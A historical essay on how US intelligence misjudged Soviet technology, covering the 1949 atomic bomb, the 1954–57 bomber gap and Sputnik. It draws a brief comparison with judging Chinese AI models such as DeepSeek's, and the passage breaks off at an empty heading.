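# How states misjudge the technology of closed rivals, from Sputnik to DeepSeek

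## What it means to misjudge a closed rival

A closed rival is a competing state that withholds, or lets its organisations withhold, the facts outsiders need to judge its technology. Outsiders must judge it anyway because budgets, weapons programmes and treaties depend on their conclusions. The United States faced this problem with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and American officials and researchers now ask similar questions about China's artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders have made both underestimates, which fall below what later evidence showed, and overestimates, which fall above it. Both terms mean little unless the quantity and date are specified, as the first Soviet atomic bomb illustrates.

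### The Soviet bomb of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, American analysts had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The analysts worked for the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical arm of the young Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over two more years of study they moved towards the later end of that range, which made their estimate more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, President Harry Truman could read in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable.

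The analysts reasoned mostly from the supply of uranium. The Americans controlled nearly all the high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while ore from Soviet mines was often 1 or 2 percent. The analysts used prewar geological surveys to work out how much uranium the Soviets could have, and the American wartime project to work out how long each step should take. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. They counted forward at the American pace and arrived at January 1950 as the earliest conceivable date for a single Soviet bomb.

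This left out several Soviet advantages. Soviet scientists knew a bomb would work, could read what the US government had published about its own project, and had spies and German specialists. ORE did not believe the spying had helped at all.

The analysts also had evidence that pointed the other way. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making exceptionally pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month. Steury notes that the entire United States then produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed rail cars bound for a uranium works near Moscow. The analysts calculated that this much calcium could make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, compared that figure with their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, and concluded that the Soviets lacked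 the ore for a programme of that size. In fact the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, trusted geological data more readily than reports from covert sources.

Better intelligence did not correct American predictions of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 a State Department official, R. Gordon Arneson, wrote that reliable evidence now supported what had been "educated guesses". He reported definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of two materials that could serve in a reactor for producing plutonium. The other was sufficiently pure graphite. He had not heard even rumours that the Soviets had it, but added that nobody could rule it out. With heavy water alone, he wrote, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before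 mid-1951. Weeks later they tested a plutonium bomb, so they had either much more heavy water than the Americans thought or graphite the Americans had not heard about.

On 3 September, filters on a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of radioactive debris. According to declassified records assembled by Burr (2009), this was the 112th alert from a detection system that the Air Force had begun to build in 1947; earthquakes and other natural events had set off the previous 111. Foreign Policy (2019) reports that on 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. Two laboratories analysed the samples, British aircraft collected more north of Scotland, and navy scientists found fission products in rain water from Alaska and Washington. This evidence showed that the bomb had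 used plutonium and dated the explosion to within a few days. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the explosion, ORE issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been off by "a few months". Senator Brien McMahon, its chairman, responded by reading out the estimate that gave mid-1953 as the likely date. Each had some support, since the bomb came about ten months before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible and nearly four years before the likely one.

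### Four things an observer can get wrong

The error of 1949 was about when a capability would exist. Capability means what a rival can do or build, and intention means what it has decided to do or build. An observer who correctly judges that a capability exists can still be wrong about how many units the rival has, how fast that number is growing, what the rival intends, or what it has spent. These questions call for different evidence. For example, radioactive dust on a filter showed that the Soviets had a bomb, but not how many they had stored.

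The Americans went back to reasoning about factories for that count. In April 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* gave a "highly tentative" forecast of the Soviet stockpile. Decades later Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who specialize in counting nuclear arsenals, drew up their own table, which CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reproduces.

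| Year | CIA forecast of April 1950, bombs at mid-year | Norris and Kristensen's later figure for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 |

In forecasts made on the same day, CIA analysts appear to have overestimated the stock for 1950 and underestimated how fast it would grow. Their forecast for 1950 was two to four times too high, but the middle of their range grows about sevenfold in three years, while the later figures grow 24-fold. The comparison is rough because it sets mid-year forecasts against annual figures.

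The benchmark for these forecasts also comes from outsiders and can be disputed. Burr writes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If so, the forecasts for 1951 and 1952 were also too high. He makes a similar criticism of an Air Force paper of October 1949, which said the Soviets could bomb the north-western United States and fly home. An agency could go from underestimating the Soviets to greatly overestimating them within weeks, once the question changed from whether they had a bomb to what they could do with it.

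Growth is the hardest of these quantities to check at the time, because the evidence comes later. Most of the alarm in 1957–61 about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles that could reach one superpower from the other) was about missiles the Soviet Union had not yet built.

Intentions leave even fewer traces. In April 1950 the CIA admitted that it had no factual information on any decision or plan of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. It reasoned instead from Communist doctrine and past conduct, and judged that Soviet leaders preferred to spread their system by revolution and would avoid a war with a stronger United States. ORE had taken a similar line through the late 1940s. Steury considers that later research has vindicated its view of Soviet intentions, although its estimate of when the Soviets would have the bomb was wrong by years.

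The opposite happened in 1962. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) re-examines the estimate of 19 September on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba, for which Kent was responsible as head of the CIA's estimating office. His analysts had seen arms deliveries accelerate, but they misjudged what the Soviet Union would decide to do, thinking it "highly unlikely" that it would put offensive ballistic missiles on the island (quoted in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*).

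Spending belongs in the same category as intention because both concern choices made inside the rival. Outsiders may be able to inspect a finished weapon or program but not the builder's accounts, which show what it cost.

### How the American agencies wrote an estimate

ORE had failed to foresee the bomb and the Korean War, and both failures counted heavily against it. The CIA broke up the office in late 1950. Its successors produced a new kind of document, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes NIEs as these agencies' most formal assessments of national security issues, and adds that parts of the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons were significantly inaccurate.

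CIA staff wrote most of an estimate's first draft, using contributions from the State Department, the armed services and other agencies. A Board of National Estimates oversaw the text, and a committee of the agencies' intelligence chiefs then reviewed it. The finished paper belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and spoke for the agencies as a group. The chiefs could argue with him but not outvote him. He could not make them agree, and an agency that still objected could record its dissent in a footnote, stating what the essay *On the Accuracy* calls "an opinion in conflict with the judgment in the text".

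The CIA had tried a clumsier form of this in its April 1950 paper on the Soviet bomb. It circulated a draft in February, saw from the comments that quick agreement was impossible, and published its own view with the dissents attached rather than "a watered-down version". The Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence director concurred. The State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each wrote a dissent, and they disagreed with one another as well as with the CIA.

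A reader of these papers therefore has to ask which agency held a view, and whether it appeared in the main text or in a note. "The Americans believed" often means that most of the agencies did. The system's overall accuracy is also hard to measure. Clark, in *Notes on Estimating*, counted more than a thousand national estimates in the seventeen years after the first one appeared in 1950. *On the Accuracy* recounts its author's attempt to calculate a batting average for them, abandoned partly because each paper contains many separate judgements.

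### What each kind of evidence can show

The physicists and engineers at ORE had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers. But open discussion of atomic energy in the Soviet Union had stopped when the Second World War began, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. Published material could also be exact but old, like the prewar geological surveys.

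Agents, defectors and returning travellers can report what one person saw. The German physicist Adolf Krebs went to the Soviet Union for a job interview in 1946, then returned and crossed to the West with the location of a uranium works and the names of the Germans who ran it. Other witnesses saw sites only from outside. In a report reproduced in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, a repatriate gave the height of the electrified fence and the size of the six brick buildings at a rumoured atomic plant in Soviet Central Asia, but could not say what the buildings were for. Human sources were also scarce. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes a country where foreigners could visit few places and citizens who talked to them risked the attention of the secret police.

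Intercepted messages help locate people and events. Western intelligence used the German scientists' heavily censored letters home to work out where they lived and who worked with whom, but learned nothing from the letters about their progress in the laboratory. Radio signals from a missile in flight are similarly limited, since they can show that a test took place and something about how the missile performed, but not how many more a factory is making.

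Photographs are the best way to count large objects in the open. Interpreters used wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld to find the calcium building and check the production figures from the source inside. From the later 1950s, U-2 aircraft and then Corona satellites extended this method to the Soviet interior. However, finding no sign of an object in photographs is weak evidence that it doesn't exist unless they cover most of the places it could be. Photographs also can't show what a state plans to produce next year.

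A rival's own claims can also mislead. The Soviet leadership wanted to keep the 1949 test secret to avoid spurring the Americans on. Within a month, after Truman had exposed the test, Soviet statements gave the false impression that the country had possessed the bomb since 1947. Official boasts are evidence of what a government wants others to believe, so analysts need independent evidence to compare them with. In the calcium case, evidence from an agent, shipping papers, a laboratory sample and photographs all agreed.

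### AI models, and the secrets of companies

In AI, states have to judge a rival's models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer trains a model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights to improve its results. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can lose that status as better ones appear.

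Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers usually count it in arithmetic operations, which they can work out from the number of chips, the speed at which the chips actually ran and the length of the run. It is a rough measure of the resources a developer put into training. A benchmark measures the trained model's performance, using a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores allow comparison between models from different countries, although a score can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the same tasks.

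An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and test. Outsiders can therefore learn much about what the model can do, but far less about what its developer spent. They can estimate the compute used in the final training run from the number of parameters and the quantity of training data, but the data figure usually comes from the developer, and the weights contain no record of abandoned experiments. This uncertainty about spending mattered a great deal when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025.

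It also matters who keeps the secret. Stalin's security ministry ran the Soviet atomic sites directly, so a single authority decided what information left them. An AI company hides its data, methods and stock of chips chiefly from competitors, as American companies also do, and its own government may not know everything it holds. But a company needs customers and recruits, so it publishes papers and lets outsiders use its models. In the 1940s American analysts could glimpse the inputs to the Soviet programme, such as calcium, ore and German chemists, but they saw nothing of the bomb itself until it was tested. Outsiders can often examine a commercial AI model within hours of its release, but they have to guess the inputs. They also cannot tell what the state behind a company intends from the company's decision to release or withhold a model alone.

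## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

After misdating the Soviet bomb, American agencies had to judge whether Soviet aircraft could carry one to the United States. The bomber gap was the American belief, from about 1954 to 1957, that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers. The Soviets already had two medium bombers: the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, and the Tu-16, a twin-engined jet that NATO called the Badger. Both could reach most American targets only on one-way missions. Two four-engined heavy bombers with longer range caused the alarm. The Myasishchev M-4, or Bison, was a jet that looked comparable to the American B-52. The Tupolev Tu-95, or Bear, had turboprop engines and was slower, but could fly farther.

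American analysts had expected the Soviets to build such aircraft eventually. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates, the analysts assumed the Soviets would move step by step from their B-29 copy to a jet like the B-52, probably with something like the older American B-36 in between. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

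### Ten aircraft over Moscow

A single Bison bomber appeared in the Moscow May Day parade of 1954. In late April 1955, Western observers saw up to ten flying in formation during rehearsals for the next parade. On 27 April the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, heard how this sighting changed the estimate. The briefing notes, *May Day* (1955), contain both the old forecast and the start of a new one.

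The agencies had expected series production to begin in the third quarter of 1955. On that schedule, the first jet heavy bombers would reach operational units at the end of 1956, and only 50 would be in service by mid-1957. But ten were seen flying together in April 1955, which didn't fit the schedule, so the Air Force reworked the figures. Because an air force can rarely fly all its aircraft at once, it assumed that at least 17 existed. From this it estimated that production had started in August 1954 and projected 55 aircraft by the end of 1955. It then assumed that Soviet factories would speed up to a peak of 13 aircraft a month by the end of 1957, for a total of 247.

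The increase from ten to 17 was modest. The other 230 aircraft came from an assumed rate of growth, and observers at a rehearsal could not know a factory's production rate two and a half years later.

The sightings corrected a mistake about timing, since the Soviets had clearly begun production earlier than the agencies expected. But the old forecast of 50 Bisons, which the Air Force discarded, was more accurate than its replacement. In May 1957 the CIA's Board of National Estimates reviewed the evidence and concluded in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons.

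The Air Force may also have overrated the aircraft itself. The Council heard that a Bison could fly from Siberia to a line between Santa Barbara and Duluth and back without refuelling. A year later, CIA director Allen Dulles prepared a presentation for a Senate committee, *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), which stated that a Bison needed one in-flight refuelling to reach Los Angeles or Detroit and return.

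### The fly-past of July 1955

The best-known story about the bomber gap comes from the Aviation Day show at Tushino, near Moscow, in July 1955. According to the CIA history, what appear to have been the same ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, giving the impression of at least 20. Allowing for aircraft on the ground, analysts could then assume a fleet of up to 40. Michael Krepon instead writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) that ten Bears and Bisons passed over the stand six times, and the Americans extrapolated from a sighting of 60 bombers.

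The evidence for either version is thin. The CIA's historians cite a book by Lawrence Freedman on American intelligence and hedge the claim with "appear" and "apparently". Krepon gives no source, and his figure of 60 aircraft seen together is hard to reconcile with the analysts' estimate of January 1956, which credited Soviet units with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. At the ratio the Air Force had used in April, a sighting of 60 would have implied about 100. The estimate of 40 Bisons does match the CIA version.

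The dates are stronger evidence against the claim that the fly-past caused the bomber gap. The Air Force had reached its figure of 247 in April, more than two months earlier, from aircraft that observers saw together in a single formation. Observers also later saw larger numbers without any circling, including 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), the agencies treated that sighting as beyond any possibility of a hoax.

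If the Soviets did circle the same Bisons past observers, they doubled the analysts' count from about 20 to about 40. That would be a substantial error about the current force, but the analysts' forecast for 1959 was ten times the larger figure, and they based it on reasoning about factories and Soviet intentions. The Soviets also displayed the Bear at Tushino for the first time, flying three of them without circling. Western observers had already seen a new turboprop aircraft of heavy-bomber size at the April rehearsals. Analysts now thought the Bear was in series production too, which suggested a build-up of both types.

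### From 40 Bisons to 500

In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies agreed on a new National Intelligence Estimate, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They forecast that the Soviet bomber force would grow from 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in January 1956 to 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They expected the Soviets to build about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears to reach those numbers. Going from about 40 Bisons to 700 in three and a half years would require building nearly 16 a month, more than the peak rate the Air Force had assumed in 1955.

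The agencies admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They relied instead on judgements about what Soviet leaders would want. They reasoned that these leaders would feel bound to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, would have to depend mainly on aircraft while missiles matured, and would therefore put a substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies added that the Soviets might choose to concentrate on missiles instead.

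Ten months later, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), a special estimate of 15 January, raised the forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. Yet its figures for October 1956 were still 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, the same as in January. As other signs of growth, it cited a rise in the number of Soviet bomber regiments from 48 to 61 during 1956 and Soviet work on refueling bombers in flight.

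The Army's intelligence chief dissented in a footnote that identified the forecast's weak point, its reliance on a much faster production rate than analysts had observed. To reach 500 Bisons, the Soviets would have to add more than ten a month, but the evidence suggested that they were building two or three, a rate that had stayed roughly constant for some time. He wanted a range of 180 to 500, with the lower figure based on the present rate. Even the lower figure was too high, because the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

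### The U-2 photographs

By then the CIA had photographed Soviet bomber bases with its new high-altitude aircraft, the U-2. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, the U-2 made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. Photo interpreters found none at any of the nine long-range bomber bases that the July flights had covered. Dulles later called the pictures "million-dollar" photographs.

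The agencies issued their highest forecast of Soviet bomber strength more than four months after the interpreters had finished their first evaluation of the photographs, so the CIA account oversimplifies when it treats the photographs as the end of the controversy. The photographs covered nine bases, while the agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home airfields. Observers had seen 22 Bisons in April, so some had to be outside those nine. The photographs were good evidence against a large force already spread across the bases, but not against a later build-up.

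The CIA's precautions also kept the evidence from people who needed it. Its Office of Security tied each clearance for U-2 photographs to a particular position, kept the photographs in a secure room and barred the information from CIA publications. Many analysts who worked on intelligence estimates never had access to the information.

The agencies lowered their forecasts mainly because far fewer bombers had entered service than they had projected. In August 1956 they had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by mid-1957. In its memorandum of May 1957, the CIA board put the probable numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, and agreed that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800 heavy bombers for 1960. It still advised against an immediate correction, because several more months of evidence would help with the more important question of the future force, and recent, inconclusive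 signs suggested that Bison production was finally rising. It also did not want to revise the bomber forecast separately from the submarine and missile forecasts in the same annual estimate. Twelve days later, in their paper on deception, the agencies again cited the forecast of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears.

The agencies cut the forecast in November, in CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), and cut it much further in 1958. John Eisenhower, the president's son and then a White House aide, compared the two sets of figures for a colleague. His *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* noted that the agencies now believed the Soviets had probably decided within the past year or so not to build up quickly with either aircraft.

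| Source | What the figures count | Bison | Bear | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 NIE, from the CIA history | Jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | about 100 | not a jet | – |
| Air Force, April 1955, from *May Day* | Built by end of 1957 | 247 | – | – |
| CIA, March 1956 | In service, mid-1959 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| CIA, March 1956 | Built by mid-1959 | 700 | 460 | 1,160 |
| CIA, January 1957 | In service, mid-1960 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
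| Army dissent, January 1957, from CIA | In service, mid-1960 | 180–500 | 240–300 | 420–800 |
| November 1957 NIE, from Eisenhower | Bombers and tankers, 1960 | – | – | 400–600 |
| 1958 NIE, from Eisenhower | Bombers and tankers, 1960 | – | – | 100–200 |
| Later CIA history | Actual aircraft | fewer than 100 built | about 100 kept in service | – |

The services disagreed about the November 1957 figures. The Air Force held that they covered only bombers, not the tankers that would refuel them. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy accepted only the lower end. These positions matched the services' interests, since the Air Force wanted more bombers of its own and the others competed with it for money. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that anyone distorted the figures on purpose.

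Later writers disagree about both the forecast and the outcome, partly because they count different things. The blog post *Bomber Gap* (2010) says the Americans predicted 800 Bisons by 1960 and the Soviets built 150 of the bomber version. In the estimates, 800 was the total for Bisons and Bears together. The CIA's historians put the whole Bison run below 100, and their history deserves more weight than an unsigned post. Either figure is far below the 500 in the forecast. The 1954 forecast of about 100 jet heavy bombers was closer to the truth than any estimate the agencies wrote in the next three years.

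### A Soviet hoax, or the analysts' own assumptions

The agencies considered the possibility of a hoax at the time. A presidential panel under the scientist James Killian had asked them to examine how far an enemy might be manipulating their information, and they responded with the estimate on deception of 28 May 1957. They noted that an exaggerated bomber force could have served Soviet interests by pushing the United States into needless spending or excessive caution.

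They began with the 34 bombers that observers had seen together in April 1956, which the Soviets could not have faked. Then they supposed that the rest of their evidence was false and asked whether faking it would have been worth the trouble. They judged a hoax about current strength unlikely, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to make the force look larger. The Soviets could also easily have hidden or altered much of the latest evidence, which had led analysts to lower their figures. This is a reasonable argument about 1956, but it doesn't settle what happened in July 1955, which the body of the paper does not discuss.

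The agencies were less sure about the future force. They thought it possible but unlikely that the Soviets were keeping a small bomber programme going just to mislead the Americans about their later plans. They had almost no direct evidence and argued from general principles. They reasoned that the Soviets needed a force that could strike another continent, that only manned bombers could provide most of it for some years, and that the Soviets would therefore build bombers. The CIA paper concedes at the end of its discussion of bombers that the analysts might have deceived themselves, perhaps with Soviet help.

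That argument is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will choose what one would choose in its place. The United States had built long-range bombers in quantity, and its analysts expected the Soviets to do the same with the Bison and the Bear. But the Soviet air force had concentrated on fighters and on light and medium bombers during the Second World War. According to the CIA's historians, the Soviets apparently never found the Bison satisfactory, and by the late 1950s at the latest they had decided to concentrate on intercontinental missiles. The agencies had mentioned this alternative in March 1956 but set it aside.

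Self-deception explains the forecasts better than a hoax does. The Air Force made its first large projection before the fly-past, and the agencies kept raising the figures while their own count of Bisons did not change. Overestimates of Soviet airpower also predated the Bison. Verrier, in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, traces them to the early 1940s and compares American assessments of Soviet jet fighters in 1945–53 with production figures from Soviet and Russian sources. He studies fighters, so he can't settle what happened at Tushino, but analysts with that history could easily have overestimated the bomber force without being tricked.

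### Congress and the B-52

The public argument began in May 1955, before the fly-past, when the American trade magazine *Aviation Week* accused high civilian officials of apparently deceiving the public by not disclosing which aircraft had flown near Moscow, according to the newspaper report *New Russian Planes*. The following year Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, held three months of hearings on airpower. In a presentation for Symington's committee, Dulles estimated that the Soviets had about 90 heavy bombers in April 1956 and would have 700 by mid-1959. General Curtis LeMay testified that the Soviets would be stronger than the United States from 1958. According to Arms Control Wonk, the hearings concluded that the Soviet Union already had more bombers in the B-52's class than the United States, and would achieve superiority in the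 air between 1958 and 1960 unless the U.S. Air Force received more money.

The U-2 photographs arrived soon afterwards, but the government could not mention them. In November 1956 the CIA began to give out lower figures for Bison production without naming the source. Some members of Congress, who did not know that the U-2 existed, suggested either that someone had inflated the earlier figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to hold down military spending. The CIA evidently expected more questions, since in March 1957 it sent a copy of its *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957) to its legislative counsel, who dealt with Congress.

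According to the CIA account, the White House turned down Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets because of the photographs. The refusal came too late to affect any purchases that the scare had already led Congress or the Air Force to make.

It is harder to establish how much the bomber gap added to the American fleet, which popular accounts say it drove to more than 2,500 bombers. Pressure for more bombers predated the Bison. In January 1948 a presidential commission called for 120 more than President Truman thought advisable. A fleet of 2,500 must also have included many medium bombers such as the B-47, which the Air Force first deployed in 1953, a year before the Bison appeared over Moscow.

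## Sputnik, 1957: a surprise that had been forecast

The American agencies had not yet cut their bomber forecasts when public attention moved to rockets. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The metal sphere, slightly larger than a basketball, carried a radio transmitter around the Earth about every 96 minutes. The launch shocked many Americans, although Soviet scientists had announced the programme more than two years earlier and American intelligence had judged in writing that a launch was possible in 1957.

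### The announcements and the forecasts

Both superpowers planned their satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of research on the Earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the American warnings through declassified CIA files. The White House announced its satellite plan in July 1955, and the Soviets announced theirs soon after. At a conference in 1956, Soviet scientists spoke of launching 12 to 14 satellites, while the Americans planned six. In the summer of 1957, the Soviet magazine *Radio* told radio amateurs to listen for satellite signals near 20 and 40 megahertz.

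But some Soviet statements suggested a delay. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Leonid Sedov, whom it regarded as the programme's lead scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. CIA staff could not tell whether he was admitting a difficulty or trying to make the Americans relax.

The official forecasts nevertheless moved towards 1957. In December 1955 the agencies wrote in CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) that the Soviets "could have a relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958". A month later the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence thought a satellite was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets spared no cost. The next full estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), published on 12 March, predicted a major Soviet effort to be first and judged that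 the Soviets had "the capability of orbiting, in 1957, a satellite vehicle".

These forecasts were accurate about the date of a first launch but less so about what would follow. In 1955 the agencies did not expect a satellite that could gather and transmit data on the upper atmosphere until 1963, but Sputnik 2 carried instruments for measuring solar radiation and cosmic rays in November 1957.

The March estimate also addressed whether the Soviets could launch a satellite, not whether they intended to. CIA reviewers made this point in 1958, in a passage that Ryan and Keeley quote. They recalled being "very proud of ourselves" when Sputnik flew, then added, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." Another internal review found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

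### The last six months

In April 1957 the CIA obtained new information suggesting that the Soviets were preparing to launch either an ICBM on a test flight or a satellite. In May Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, showed President Dwight Eisenhower U-2 evidence of missile activity at Tyuratam, a test range in Kazakhstan. Analysts had earlier expected the satellite to go up from an older range, Kapustin Yar. The analysts were right to be unsure whether the launch would be a missile or a satellite, because the Soviets were preparing to use the same rocket for both.

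From outside the government, V. A. Nekrassoff, a former colonel in the tsar's army, wrote to Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles that the Soviets might launch a satellite on 17 September, the hundredth birthday of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Dulles's reply to Quarles survives in a damaged scan (Dulles, 1957, *Letter to the Honorable Donald Quarles from Allen W. Dulles*). The attached CIA memorandum of 27 June gives reasons for and against the date, calls the information on timing "very sketchy" and concludes that the evidence did not yet support a statement of probability. The introduction to the CIA's online collection of Sputnik documents says that the same office reported an "imminent" launch that June, a stronger claim than its chief made at the time.

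A better clue came in a CIA report of 17 July, which passed on a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come in September or October. But on 30 September another report quoted a Soviet scientist at a conference in Washington as saying that the satellite was still being tested. The Soviets launched it on the last day of the conference.

Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, remembered a much firmer warning. She said in an interview years later that by May her unit had the launch angle and a window of 20 September to 4 October. She urged Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division, to circulate the information, but he refused because he didn't believe anything the Soviets said publicly. Ryan and Keeley found no report giving such a date before July, so she may have remembered the evidence as arriving two months earlier than it did.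 Even so, her story shows a real difficulty, since the Soviets' public claims were true this time but White had reason to distrust a government that had lied about when it first had the atomic bomb.

More precise intelligence might not have changed American policy, because Eisenhower had already chosen a slower route. In 1955 his administration rejected an Army proposal based on the existing Redstone missile and chose the Navy's Vanguard, whose rocket still needed two new stages and would not be ready before 1958. He wanted a satellite that looked scientific, gave away no military technology and did not delay the missile programme. He also hoped it would establish that one country's satellite could pass over another's territory, which would help later reconnaissance satellites.

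In May 1955 the National Security Council advised Eisenhower that the first nation to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, called it a race "we cannot afford to lose". The administration therefore had warnings about public opinion as well as Soviet rockets, but did not act on either.

### What a satellite proves about a missile

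An ICBM and a satellite both need a rocket that can reach very high speed. For an orbit, the speed at any point is

v = √[μ(2/r − 1/a)]

where r is the distance from the centre of the Earth, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². Sputnik's height ranged from 215 to 939 kilometres. At the lowest point r was about 6,586 kilometres and a about 6,948, which gives a speed of nearly 8.0 kilometres per second. By the same mechanics, and ignoring air resistance, a warhead needs about 7.2 kilometres per second to reach a target 5,500 nautical miles away, the range that the agencies used to define an ICBM. The satellite had to go faster, but a hydrogen bomb weighed far more.

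The satellites' masses therefore mattered as evidence of the rocket's power.

| Satellite | Launch | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | 84 kg |
| Sputnik 2, carrying the dog Laika | 3 November 1957 | 508 kg |
| Explorer 1 (US Army) | 31 January 1958 | 14 kg |
| Vanguard 1 (US Navy) | 17 March 1958 | 1.5 kg |

Sputnik 1 was six times as heavy as Explorer 1, and Sputnik 2 was about 36 times as heavy. Sputnik 1's weight surprised some American scientists. The National Security Council's minutes for 10 October, which the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, record a suggestion to members that someone had misplaced a decimal point. The satellite would then have weighed about 18 pounds instead of 184, close to the 21 pounds planned for the full Vanguard satellite. The Council seemed to accept Dulles's figure. He also explained that the Soviets had combined their satellite and missile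 programmes, which helped account for their speed.

The Soviet lead in lifting power was real, and American analysts had underestimated it. In March they had pictured an ICBM with a 1,500-pound warhead and two 100-ton motors in its first stage. The actual rocket carried four times that payload, about 6,000 pounds, and produced more than twice the thrust, about a million pounds, according to Parkinson and Potter in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history of the CIA's work on Soviet missiles. But the bigger rocket was not a better weapon in every respect. Soviet designers had needed it because they expected to carry a heavy bomb, while the Americans expected to build lighter warheads.

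Sputnik did not show whether such a warhead would survive the intense heat of re-entering the atmosphere at several kilometres per second, because a satellite does not have to return intact. According to the CIA estimate seven months earlier, a satellite required solving many of the problems of a long-range missile, "except for the re-entry problem". The Soviets had not solved that problem. On 21 August they had flown the same type of rocket over its full test range, but the dummy warhead broke up on the way down.

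The launch also could not show that the missile was accurate. An error in speed that only slightly changes a satellite's orbit can make a warhead miss its target by many miles. One successful flight was weak evidence that the rocket was reliable, and it had failed in earlier tests that year. Most importantly, Sputnik did not show that the Soviet Union had deployed missiles with crews and launch sites ready for war.

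Before October, American officials were unsure even of the August test. When TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced it, the CIA's deputy director told a congressional subcommittee that the available intelligence could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Sputnik removed much of that doubt, because its signal, which anyone with a suitable receiver could hear, showed that the Soviets had a very large rocket. Many people then also believed that an operational missile force would soon follow.

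### How Washington reacted

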